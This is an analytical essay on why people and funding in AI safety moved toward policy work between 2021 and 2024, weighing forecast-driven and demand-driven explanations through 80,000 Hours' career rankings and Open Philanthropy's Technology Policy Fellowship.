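# Career advice, policy fellowships and job postings as evidence of AI safety's turn to policy

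## The question and the two explanations

The field of AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing very large-scale harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Most of its early work was technical. Researchers studied alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably do what their designers want, even when the systems become far more capable than the designers. AI governance addresses the same dangers through the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that steer how people build and use AI.

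The policy turn was a shift of people, money and career advice in AI safety from technical research toward government and policy work between 2021 and 2024. Three public records trace it: the ranking of career paths by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the American programmes that place technology experts in government offices, and the advertised jobs in AI governance. Its cause is less clear. People in the field may have come to expect powerful AI sooner, or governments may have started asking for people who understood it.

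### Who advises and who pays

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Two Oxford students started it in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board, and had advised more than 7,500 people one to one by early 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that over 3,000 people have said they changed their career plans significantly because of it.

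Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the two give away over $4 billion across all causes, and that it began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

A placement fellowship pays an expert's salary for a fixed term of work in a government office or think tank, called the host office. The host gets a specialist without paying for one, and the specialist learns how government works from the inside.

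Funding connects the three records. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations at about £45 million by January 2026. Over £20 million of that, or at least 44 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave in every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2021. 80,000 Hours also draws on its funder's research. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 account of the grants he led at Open Philanthropy, lists advice on AI policy careers among the work his team funded, and names 80,000 Hours' career guides, podcast episodes and job listings among the work he had found helpful. Open Philanthropy also set up its own placement fellowship. The three records are therefore weak as independent evidence, because if a handful of people at the funder changed their minds, the change could show up in all three.

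### The governance field before 2022

AI governance hardly existed as a named subject in the mid-2010s. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant. Ord now counts hundreds of practitioners. At the start of 2022, perhaps sixty people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-run effects, though many more worked on nearer-term matters such as the rules for self-driving cars. Research posts were so scarce that a newcomer had to quickly become one of the few dozen leading people in the subject. Government and political jobs had room for far more people.

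Ideas were as scarce as jobs. Muehlhauser wanted to fund goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", by which he meant software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. He found it hard to name any. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty". In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 60 per cent is instead the chance of losing 50 units, the expected value falls to 10 units and the price of each rises to $100,000. Much of the money went to research, training and field-building, as one would expect from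 a funder unsure which laws to support.

The doubt persisted into 2023. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people thought to be knowledgeable about the field in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It asked about 53 possible goals, and gave limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck and the reason for asking. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, including licences for developing the most capable AI models, tracking of advanced chips and compulsory reporting of certain AI incidents. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail to put into effect immediately. He said he was sharing them because many people had been asking him for such ideas after recent AI advances. He did not say who was asking, so they could have been officials looking for a policy or colleagues alarmed by the advances.

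### Two explanations

Timelines are beliefs about when AI that can transform society will arrive. People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, which hides the range of dates they think plausible. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and the median is 2030, but the 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A forecast update is a dated, published change in a timeline. It can raise the chance of an early arrival considerably while hardly moving the median.

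The first explanation is that changes in forecasts caused the policy turn. People in AI safety came to think they had less time than they had thought, and they moved to work that could have an effect in that time. Even without certainty, a higher chance that advanced AI would arrive early could be reason enough to move, since the world is least prepared for that case.

The second explanation attributes the turn to government demand for AI expertise, shown by funded posts, hiring orders or offices willing to host fellows. On this account, officials had questions about AI that their own staff could not answer, and people who already cared about AI safety went to answer them. Their timelines might not have changed for years, but the jobs or invitations were new.

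Demand in this sense is narrower than need. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit, runs an AI safety fellowship. Its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* justifies the fellowship by citing Washington's growing awareness that it must regulate frontier AI and the capabilities its institutions will need. This shows what an organization that supplies fellows thinks government needs. An office that agrees to take a fellow provides stronger evidence of demand, though it might welcome any free help. An agency that spends its own budget on an AI post provides the strongest evidence.

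### Why shorter timelines need not favour policy

The first explanation is incomplete because many policy careers are slow. Ord's list of activities that produce results only after several years includes rising through a large organisation or government and training promising students in AI governance. A graduate who joins a ministry at 23 and hopes to have real influence at 40 is relying on long timelines. If that graduate comes to expect transformative AI within five years, it may be sensible to leave.

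Ord's list also includes completing a PhD and doing foundational research, so some technical work is slow too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) starts from the same observation, that different strategies make sense for short timelines than for long ones. Shorter timelines favor fast work over slow, but research and policy each include both kinds. Shorter timelines therefore can't explain the turn to policy without a further premise.

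One possible explanation is that some policy work is quick. A mid-career engineer who takes a one-year placement in a Senate office can be useful within months.

The other explanation is that policy can lengthen the time available. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society longer to prepare and to solve the problems it would bring. Akash (2022) had already made the same argument to the effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, posted on 5 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

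A little algebra shows how much depends on this premise. If T years remain before advanced AI, one more technical researcher adds T years of research. Someone who delays advanced AI by d years gives N existing researchers a total of N × d more years. Buying time is therefore the better choice when d is greater than T/N. With 300 researchers and 15 years left, the delay has to exceed about 18 days. With 6 years left, it has to exceed only a little over a week, so on these figures shorter timelines favour policy.

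But d may depend on T. The forum user Linch, who half agreed with Akash, replied that there were maybe 300 alignment researchers and maybe 30,000 people trying to advance AI's capabilities, which would make buying time a hundred times less efficient on average. One way to get this ratio is to assume that one person's effort slows the work of those 30,000 by one part in 30,000. The delay is then T/30,000, and the gain to research is 300 × T/30,000, or T/100, whereas a technical researcher would have contributed T. The ratio is a hundred to one whether AI is five years away or fifty. Shorter timelines strengthen the case for delay only if the length of the delay is roughly fixed, such as a year that a licensing law or a treaty might add. Linch's numbers were guesses, and a well-placed official might cause more delay than the average person. Still, somebody who moved into policy because of a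 forecast must have believed either that the delay would be roughly fixed or that the policy job would have an effect quickly.

If people moved into policy because time was short, short placements for people who are already trained should have grown more than long civil service apprenticeships, which might even have declined.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ first in the order of events they imply. If forecasts drove the turn, people should have updated their forecasts before deciding to move, and at least some should have moved before any office was asking for them. If demand drove it, the funded posts and willing hosts should have come first, and people who had for years expected advanced AI to arrive early should have stayed in technical work until the posts appeared.

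The order is informative but not decisive. Beliefs change before anyone publishes them, and officials want help before they have a budget for it, so the dated evidence for both explanations lags behind the changes themselves. The supply of experts can also create demand. For example, a fellow who does well in a congressional office may convince the office that it needs a permanent AI adviser. And a single event, with the release of ChatGPT the obvious candidate, could have both changed forecasts and led governments to seek help.

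The reasons people give should differ as well. People who moved because of forecasts should talk about how much time is left. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is a clear example, though it came after the main period. It justifies a narrower focus on the grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, is plausible within the next decade. People who moved because of demand should mention vacancies, hosts and requests for help. Some reasons fall in between. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that people can still shape the laws, norms and institutions around AI because these are still forming. This is a claim about opportunity, which could be true even if no official had asked for staff.

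An organisation may also give both reasons at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment since about 2003, announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wrote that it had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it expected. The reception was the bigger surprise, because people at MIRI already had short timelines and the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made only some of them more pessimistic. However, people can be receptive to these arguments without wanting to hire those who make them.

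Stated reasons deserve some suspicion. A fellowship that needs congressional offices of both parties to accept its fellows has a strong incentive to talk about technical expertise and leave out superintelligence, whatever its funder's motives. If the same fellowship cited short timelines to a congressional audience, that would be much better evidence of its actual reasons, because it would gain nothing by saying so.

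The third prediction concerns programmes run by people with no view on timelines. Scientific societies were placing scientists in American government long before anyone there worried about transformative AI. An office that wants an AI specialist has little reason to care which programme pays, so if demand caused the turn, the older programmes should also have placed more AI specialists, and at about the same time. If forecasts caused it, growth should cluster in the programmes whose funders follow forecasts. Testing this requires counting placements and hosts. Applications are weaker evidence, because the 3,700 people who applied to FAS for 2026 could have done so for either reason.

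### Decision dates and visible dates

All of this depends on getting the dates right, and the easiest dates to find are usually the wrong ones. Each change has a decision date, when somebody decided on it, and a visible date, when it appears in a cohort of fellows, a published list or a count of jobs.

Suppose a funder approves a new fellowship in June 2022. Staff advertise it in the autumn and choose fellows over the winter, the fellows spend the spring finding hosts, and they start work in Washington in August 2023. If we date the programme by that first day of work, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem like probable causes because they were released shortly before it, even though the funder made the decision before either release. Visible dates can only be later than the decisions behind them, so relying on them favours whichever candidate cause happened later.

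The delay also varies between records. An editor can reorder a web page in an afternoon, but a grant to a new think tank leads to job advertisements only after the think tank has found a director and an office. Two changes agreed at the same meeting could therefore appear a year apart, and a reader who compared the visible dates would conclude that the first had led to the second.

Organisations seldom publish the date of a decision, but we can often place it between the last statement of the old policy and the first sign of the new one. MIRI said in December 2020 that its main research push had largely failed and that it was looking for other plans, and it announced its new priorities in January 2024. Those statements are three years apart, but MIRI says the shift happened in 2023. A year is still a wide range, because GPT-4 came out that March and the Senate held its AI Insight Forums in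 the autumn. A decision made in May could have been influenced by GPT-4 but not by the forums.

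## How 80,000 Hours ranks careers, and how the order changed

Changes in the career ranking are easier to date than changes in policy fellowships or job postings, because 80,000 Hours often announces them. In August 2018, it published ten "priority paths", with AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second. The two have since swapped places twice.

### How the ranking is made

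Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described the procedure in a social media thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?*. Staff begin by listing the world's most pressing problems. For each problem, they identify the main bottlenecks to progress, such as a shortage of money, researchers or people able to start new organisations. They then look for careers that would ease those bottlenecks and that at least 30 people could follow. Finally, they rank the careers by impact, assuming a person would be equally suited to all of them.

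In 2018, 80,000 Hours had offered readers much the same procedure to use themselves. Readers picked two to four problems, used the bottlenecks in those problems to identify a few suitable careers, and then estimated numerically how much good each career would do.

The 30-person rule excludes careers that might do enormous good but that almost nobody can plan on, such as becoming US president. The assumption of equal fit lets staff compare careers without knowing who will read the list, but it limits how much any one reader can learn from the list. If governance work does 20 per cent more good than technical research for a person equally good at both, an engineer who would be twice as good at research as at governance would still do more good in research. 80,000 Hours warns that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most of the jobs in a higher one. Todd called the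 ranking "sketchy" and told readers that their own fit would usually matter more.

The website director decides the final order without a formula, starting from the existing order and weighing rankings that staff and outside advisers give in surveys. A path therefore tends to keep its place until somebody makes a case for moving it, and the published order probably lags behind what the advisers think.

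Government demand affects this procedure directly, because new jobs help a path pass the 30-person test and a shortage of people to fill them is a bottleneck. Timelines affect it less directly. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive sooner would normally move AI up the list of pressing problems, but 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016. After that, a shorter timeline could reorder two AI careers only if staff thought it made one more valuable relative to the other. That needs a further argument, because policy and research each include both fast and slow work. An organisation that uses this method will naturally explain its decisions in terms of jobs and bottlenecks, even if its staff are also worried about time.

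### Two swaps in six years

| Date | Order of the two paths | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Policy first, technical research second | List of ten priority paths |
| March 2022 | Technical research first, ahead of policy | Todd's thread on the new list |
| April 2024 | Technical research first, policy second | Menu of the website |
| August 2024 | Policy first, technical research second | Announcement of the swap |
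| September 2025 | Policy first, technical research second | Ranked page of career reviews |
| June 2026 | No overall ranking | New page of top career paths |
| November 2026 | Policy listed above technical research | Menu of the website |

The first swap came in March 2022. The *Benjamin Todd* page on Upcarta, a site where people collect recommended reading, dates the thread to 25 March. The monthly round-up *EA organization updates March 2022* (2022) also reports that 80,000 Hours updated its list at that time, with important changes to the top recommendations. Todd described the changes as "since last year", which suggests that policy was still ahead at some point in 2021. 80,000 Hours therefore probably decided to demote policy between then and March 2022, at least eight months before ChatGPT was released.

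The one reason Todd gave for the swap was that demand for technical safety engineers seemed to have risen significantly over the previous few years. Most of the employers were presumably AI companies and research groups, since few government offices were looking for safety engineers. Other changes also followed from what was scarce. So much money had become available for the top problems that 80,000 Hours demoted earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) and added a path for people who could found new projects. Operations management returned to the list because new organisations were growing quickly and needed people to run them.

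The only time horizon in the thread is 50 years. Todd justified a new path on AI safety in China by saying there was a good chance that the most powerful AI systems would be developed there over that period. He wasn't forecasting when advanced AI would arrive, but he would probably have put it differently if he had been preoccupied with the next ten years.

The ranking moved away from policy early in the period when people and money in AI safety were moving toward it. Forecasts were a good reason to move policy up in the spring of 2023, after GPT-4, and government action was another that autumn, when Britain held the first AI safety summit and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. But on 25 April 2024, the 80,000 Hours website still listed technical research first and governance second.

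Leadership changes at 80,000 Hours, unrelated to AI, may explain some of the delay in changing the list. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. In the aftermath, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to run its parent charity and did not return. 80,000 Hours says the interim arrangements, which lasted until Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, made ambitious long-term plans harder.

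Governance returned to first place in August 2024. 80,000 Hours announced this in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, in the week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI. The menu still had the old order on 25 April, so the change became public at some point in the next four months or so. 80,000 Hours probably decided on it shortly before publishing it, because nothing had to happen in between.

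The swap returned the two paths to their 2018 order. The 2022 and 2024 lists alone suggest a turn to policy, but the first two places were the same in 2024 as in 2018. The rankings therefore do not show a single, one-way move toward government by people in AI safety.

AI did spread steadily through the rest of the ranking. Two of the ten paths in 2018 had AI in their names. By April 2024 four did, because 80,000 Hours had added the China path and a path for expertise in AI hardware.

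The August swap was also small. Biological risk, information security and AI hardware ranked third, fourth and fifth both in the April 2024 menu and on the page that 80,000 Hours had up in September 2025. 80,000 Hours stressed that technical research was still extremely valuable and would be the best choice for many people, and that the boundary between the two fields was blurred.

The ranking is also hard to read as a measure of demand. 80,000 Hours recalled that when it first recommended AI governance, very few jobs dealt with the most important problems, and the work was largely research on early-stage ideas. Yet policy ranked first in 2018, when there can't have been many more jobs, so a path evidently didn't need many vacancies to reach the top. Policy may have needed them to return to first place once technical research had vacancies of its own.

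### The nine reasons of August 2024

80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for moving governance back to first place. The table lists them in their original order, with the kind of consideration behind each.

| Reason | Kind of consideration |
|---|---|
| Experts are increasingly excited about "technical AI governance", the use of technical skill to shape policy | Opinion in the field |
| Many people with technical talent are choosing governance | Behaviour in the field |
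| Policy and governance jobs at leading AI organisations can affect how the technology develops | Opportunity inside companies |
| Many more governance roles are available, and governments look readier to act | Jobs and government readiness |
| Governance is less developed than technical research | Neglect |
| Industry is pushing back against policies to reduce risk | Need for advocates |
| Governance can also reduce other dangers, such as deliberate misuse and stable totalitarianism | Range of risks |
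| Faster progress and stronger competition may make it necessary to gain time for safety work | Pace of AI |
| Technical breakthroughs will still need rules to make sure that people use them | Limits of research |

One of the nine deals directly with government demand. In it, 80,000 Hours claimed that the number of roles in AI governance and policy had grown by a particularly large amount, and that governments were readier to act than they had seemed a few years before. It did not say who was hiring for those roles, and think tanks funded by philanthropic grants advertise governance jobs too. The second claim has better support. In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours listed international summits, export controls on AI hardware, Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act. But a government can pass a law without wanting to hire anyone from the AI safety community, so even this is only indirect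 evidence of demand in the sense of funded posts and willing hosts.

The reason about pace comes closest to the forecast explanation. It is a version of the argument for buying time. If AI is advancing quickly and companies are racing, strategic decisions may be needed to give technical safety work a chance to catch up. Someone who believes that progress is accelerating will normally expect advanced AI sooner, so this reason implies a belief about timelines, but 80,000 Hours did not state one. None of its nine reasons cites a forecast date or a change in anyone's estimate. Competition between companies would also be a reason to want more time whether advanced AI were five years away or twenty-five.

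Two of the reasons, that experts were excited about technical governance and that engineers were already moving into it, don't explain what persuaded those people. 80,000 Hours wrote only that the engineers thought they could make a bigger difference there. They could have reached that view after trying GPT-4, or after a call from a government office. Both reasons do show that the ranking came after at least some of the movement it recommended. August 2024 is therefore a poor date for the start of the policy turn, and a plausible cause doesn't have to fall shortly before that month.

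Some of the other reasons can't explain the change in ranking, because they applied at least as much before it. Governance was less developed than technical research in 2024, but it was even less developed in March 2022, when 80,000 Hours put technical research first. The range of dangers that good governance would reduce had not suddenly widened by 2024 either. Industry opposition was newer, because companies had faced few serious bills before then. But it could count for or against governance work, since lobbying makes advocates more useful and their success less likely.

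In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also recommended a post by its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, on the kinds of people the funder would like to see in AI governance. Part of what 80,000 Hours knew about the demand for governance staff therefore came from the organisation that paid for much of the field, though this does not make 80,000 Hours' reasons insincere.

### Decisions that 80,000 Hours did attribute to timelines

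80,000 Hours has publicly cited timelines as a reason for at least two other decisions, so the absence of a forecast date from its August 2024 reasons has some significance.

80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023. The service, which it has also called sourcing, gives hiring managers lists of promising candidates. It had run from 2018 until January 2021, when 80,000 Hours paused it because one-to-one advice looked like better value and a small staff was running too many programmes. 80,000 Hours later explained that its network of potential candidates had since grown, as had the number of promising jobs, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. Its staff had also come to think it more likely that transformative AI would arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. By mid-2025 the service had carried out 491 searches, and 80,000 Hours knew of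 24 placements where the searches had had some effect.

Shorter timelines make referring candidates look better than advising undergraduates, because advice to an undergraduate may take five or ten years to have an effect, while a name passed to a hiring manager can fill a vacancy within months. This argument applies equally to a laboratory that needs an engineer and a think tank that needs a lawyer, so it doesn't favour policy over research. The account also dates from September 2025, when concern about timelines had become the official strategy, and it may overstate how much timelines mattered to the people who made the decision two years earlier.

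The second decision is the focus on AGI that 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025. The first reason it gave was a forecast. It thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also said that there was a window in which to influence AGI before laws and norms were set, and that it was in a good position to help people do so.

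Under the new strategy, 80,000 Hours stopped looking into careers in areas unrelated to AI, with few exceptions, and raised the bar for listing jobs in them. It also set out to move faster and automate more of its work. It reports that an AI-assisted version of its candidate search cut the human effort from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. It suggested that readers considering a similar change check whether their plans fitted their own timelines and whether they should favour work that produces results sooner.

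None of this was an argument for moving from technical research to policy. The point about laws and norms somewhat favors such a move, but 80,000 Hours used it to support work on AI in general. Its September 2025 page lists the top two career paths in the same order as in August 2024. 80,000 Hours openly responded to timelines by working faster and on fewer subjects, but when it moved governance above technical research, it wrote about jobs, governments, neglect and the pace of progress.

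The contrast is suggestive, especially since Bowerman was chief executive both times and the readers were mostly the same. A forecast would not have shocked them, and 80,000 Hours had little to gain by leaving one out.

Despite this contrast, timelines may still have played a part in August 2024. If the account of the sourcing decision is right, staff had already shortened their timelines by 2023. They ranked careers by judgement, so their beliefs about timelines could easily have affected how they judged the impact of governance work, without anyone listing timelines as a separate reason.

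### The guides behind the ranking

Each career in the ranking has a longer guide, and revisions to the governance guides show how the advice changed during part of the period when the ranking order stayed the same.

80,000 Hours published its first guide to AI policy and strategy in June 2017. A successor from about December 2021, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, described the subject as possibly the most important issue of the next century. It advised readers deciding whether to enter the field to ask whether they had a reasonable chance of getting one of the top jobs it listed. The employers it singled out as hiring included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then newly independent of Oxford University.

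80,000 Hours rewrote the guide in 2023, probably between April and July. The new version cites policy ideas that Muehlhauser published in April, and a revised guide to American policy repeated its list of aims in July. In the new opening, 80,000 Hours wrote that interest in regulating AI had grown after the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that more people were discussing catastrophic risks, which might open up opportunities for policy. It presented ChatGPT as the cause of political interest, and the passage doesn't mention when AGI might arrive.

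Most of the opportunities did not exist yet. 80,000 Hours divided the field into six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing and international coordination. It cautioned that some might have no openings. It knew of few in advocacy, because no large public movement for regulation existed yet, and few in auditing, because no law required audits. There was "no roadmap" for policy, and few concrete proposals were ready for adoption.

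80,000 Hours was describing an active field by August 2024, with plenty of concrete ideas. Companies might have to meet standards for protecting their models from theft, or prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Governments might clarify who is liable for harm, or regulate access to the computing power that AI needs.

Comparing the two dates gives the best evidence in these documents for the demand explanation. By mid-2023 the staff of 80,000 Hours had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 and begun to think that transformative AI might come sooner, but they kept governance in second place when they rewrote the governance guide. By their own account, the number of jobs, the readiness of governments and the supply of workable proposals were among the things that had changed a year later. AI had also improved in the meantime, which may explain part of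 the change in ranking.

The 2023 guide also advised patience. 80,000 Hours told people at the start of their careers to build skills, contacts and credentials that they could use when a good opportunity came, and expected impactful work to arise over "the coming years and decades". It did not generally recommend planning to go straight into a government job to have an immediate effect. This would have frustrated people who wanted to enter policy because they thought very little time was left.

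80,000 Hours' American guide, *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023), makes a similar case for government, based largely on the size of the institution. Dividing the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level gives about $700,000 a year for every federal employee and about $425 million for every political appointee. 80,000 Hours treats these figures as upper bounds, because many officials share control of the same money. An argument based on the government's power, which was just as great in 2018, could explain why policy ranked first when it offered so few jobs.

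80,000 Hours also estimated, using a very simple model, that a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6 per cent of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top officials just below the political appointees. Over 40 years that comes to about two and a half years, presumably mostly near the end. The estimate is of some use to a person who expects advanced AI around 2050, but of almost none to someone who expects it by 2030.

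The American guide does mention demand. 80,000 Hours gave the government's shortage of AI skills as one of four reasons to consider the work, and thought there might be room for hundreds of people to build up relevant expertise. It described the government as "somewhat keen to hire", which is lukewarm for July 2023, a month after the Senate majority leader gave a speech on AI legislation that the guide quotes.

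80,000 Hours now sends readers of this guide to *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 article whose subtitle is about where a person can have the biggest impact. The older guide was largely about whether to go into American AI policy at all.

The general career guide, for readers with no particular interest in AI, changed later and for other reasons. 80,000 Hours published a second edition in 2023, with new advice on building skills and, because of FTX, more on avoiding harm. It planned to publish an edition with AI as a main subject in May 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), that edition would have two new chapters, on what AI is doing to the job market and on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

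### The list without a ranking

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had dropped the ranked list. Its *Top career paths* lists more than 20 careers, six of them labelled "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on the subject), grantmaking, pandemic prevention, American electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. Most of the others follow in alphabetical order.

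Neither technical safety research nor most policy work has the label, so its absence from technical research is not by itself a further step toward policy. 80,000 Hours has split the old governance path into several, and the unlabelled ones include AI policy in the US government, congressional staffing, AI policy research and AI safety advocacy. The new list therefore ranks government work on AI policy level with alignment research, and technical governance above both.

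On 9 November 2026, the menu of the 80,000 Hours website still listed governance and policy first among AI careers and technical research second. The menu is weak evidence of a ranking, because it listed grantmaking for AI safety last of nine even though grantmaking is one of the six key bottlenecks.

Timelines have meanwhile become a normal part of advice about particular careers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that money for AI safety is growing faster than the number of people able to give it away, and that much of it might take years to spend "at a time when transformative AI is approaching rapidly". Short timelines therefore make the need for grantmakers more urgent. The guide's author used to work for Coefficient Giving and interviewed its staff for the guide. Todd gave a more specific timeline in a 2026 podcast about updating career advice. He told 80,000 Hours that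 extrapolating AI companies' revenue growth for another three years seemed to imply AGI in three or four years, though his interviewer wondered how fair that extrapolation was.

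## The Open Philanthropy fellowship and the Horizon Institute

In March 2022, 80,000 Hours moved technical research ahead of policy, but its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, was preparing to put fifteen people into policy jobs in Washington as the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship. A nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, now runs the programme, and the latest round of applications closed in August 2026. We can date the programme's early decisions fairly closely from announcements, a grant record and tax filings.

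### From a hiring problem to a programme

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, traces the idea to 2019, when he was helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many people knew the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier to take policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people, but there were very few programmes he could send them to.

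The problem he describes was partly access. Employers wanted people who understood AI, but not enough to risk hiring someone new to policy. A fellowship removes most of that risk, because the employer gets a trained person for a year at no cost. The employer in his account was a think tank, though, not a government office. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million before its launch, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Some of the demand that gave Zwetsloot the idea therefore came from Open Philanthropy's own spending.

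Zwetsloot said he entered the field because he became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society. He did not say when that impact might come, and the only reason he gave for the fellowship was the hiring problem.

He had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship as a trial. It announced the fellowship in the summer of 2021. It wanted more people working on American policy related to its longtermist priorities, especially AI and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

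Open Philanthropy took questions about the programme online from 6 August 2021, and said that much of the programme's value would come from moving fellows into careers that included at least some time in the US government. This is a long-term aim, and a funder who expected transformative AI within five years would presumably have cared more about what the fellows did during the placement. But a placement of six or twelve months would also suit a funder who expected it that soon, so the programme's design is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's timelines.

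Open Philanthropy expected an "overwhelming majority" of its finalists to find a place, based on conversations with possible hosts and the record of older programmes. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019. Willing hosts therefore outnumbered fellows well before ChatGPT. However, those offices were interested in technical and scientific fellows in general, not necessarily in AI specialists.

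### How a fellow reaches a host office

The timetable has changed little since 2021. Applications close in late August or September. Open Philanthropy planned to choose its first finalists in November and December and train them from January to March, mostly online and part-time so that they could keep their jobs. The training covered government institutions and skills such as writing for policymakers. Open Philanthropy planned eight weeks of training at about seven hours a week, but the first cohort had ten weeks of sessions, according to its *Last chance to apply*, a reminder to applicants for the second cohort. Ten weeks then became the standard, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* (2024) lists the same length for the 2025 cohort.

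Finalists in the first two rounds then had two months to find a host. Staff helped them draw up a shortlist, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but finalists who did not win a place left the programme. Successful finalists worked full-time for their host for a year, or for six months if they were junior fellows (recent graduates placed at think tanks). Both groups could renew for a second term. People bound for Congress trained full-time for three weeks and then had three weeks to find an office.

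The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies, as Politico explains. According to its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, Open Philanthropy offered the second cohort $105,000 a year for fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 for health care. Horizon Institute for Public Service (2025) offered the 2026 cohort $113,000 and $75,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon doesn't want to pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Fellows also get career advice and introductions during the placement, because the aim is for them to move into permanent jobs.

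The programme selects fellows before it looks for offices to host them. An office can accept or decline the fellows who approach it, but it can't request an AI specialist. Each placement is therefore evidence that one office was willing to host a fellow, while the size of a cohort mostly reflects how many people the programme could select and train. When somebody asked in August 2021 whether there would be further rounds, Open Philanthropy said it was unsure about the supply of good applicants and, especially, about having the staff to run such a time-intensive programme. It did not mention a shortage of offices willing to host fellows.

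### Two cohorts before ChatGPT

Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022), the grant record for the first cohort, dates the award of $2,869,940 to January 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz do much of their giving. The award date is a poor guide to when Open Philanthropy made its decision, because applications had closed on 15 September 2021 and the timetable called for a chosen cohort by the end of that year. Open Philanthropy had publicly committed itself by early August 2021, and it must have decided before then, since it had already spoken to possible hosts and found a partner to train the congressional fellows.

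Open Philanthropy reported that the fellows were starting their placements in the summer of 2022. Placements therefore began about a year after the announcement and somewhat longer after the decision. Later rounds kept to the same schedule. Applications for the 2026 cohort were due by 28 August 2025, for work starting the following summer.

This gives a rough rule for dating any cohort. A funder who decided to set up a programme like this one on the day ChatGPT was released, 30 November 2022, would have missed that year's round, recruited in the late summer of 2023 and placed its first fellows in 2024. A programme inspired by the Senate's AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023 would not have placed anyone until 2025.

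Although the second cohort started work in 2023, it was not a response to ChatGPT. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy was still unsure whether it would repeat the programme, but it decided to do so within the next year. Open Philanthropy (2022) invited applications for the second cohort, citing the success of the first. Applications closed on 18 September 2022, after a short extension, 73 days before ChatGPT came out.

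ChatGPT may still have affected where the second cohort went. Most of its members were scheduled to look for hosts in March and April 2023, just as GPT-4 came out, and those going to Congress were to match in February or July. Two members of the first cohort had gone to Congress, one with Senator Martin Heinrich and one with a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. By October 2023, Politico had also named four new fellows, one each with Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal and one with the House Science Committee. At least three of the four worked on AI.

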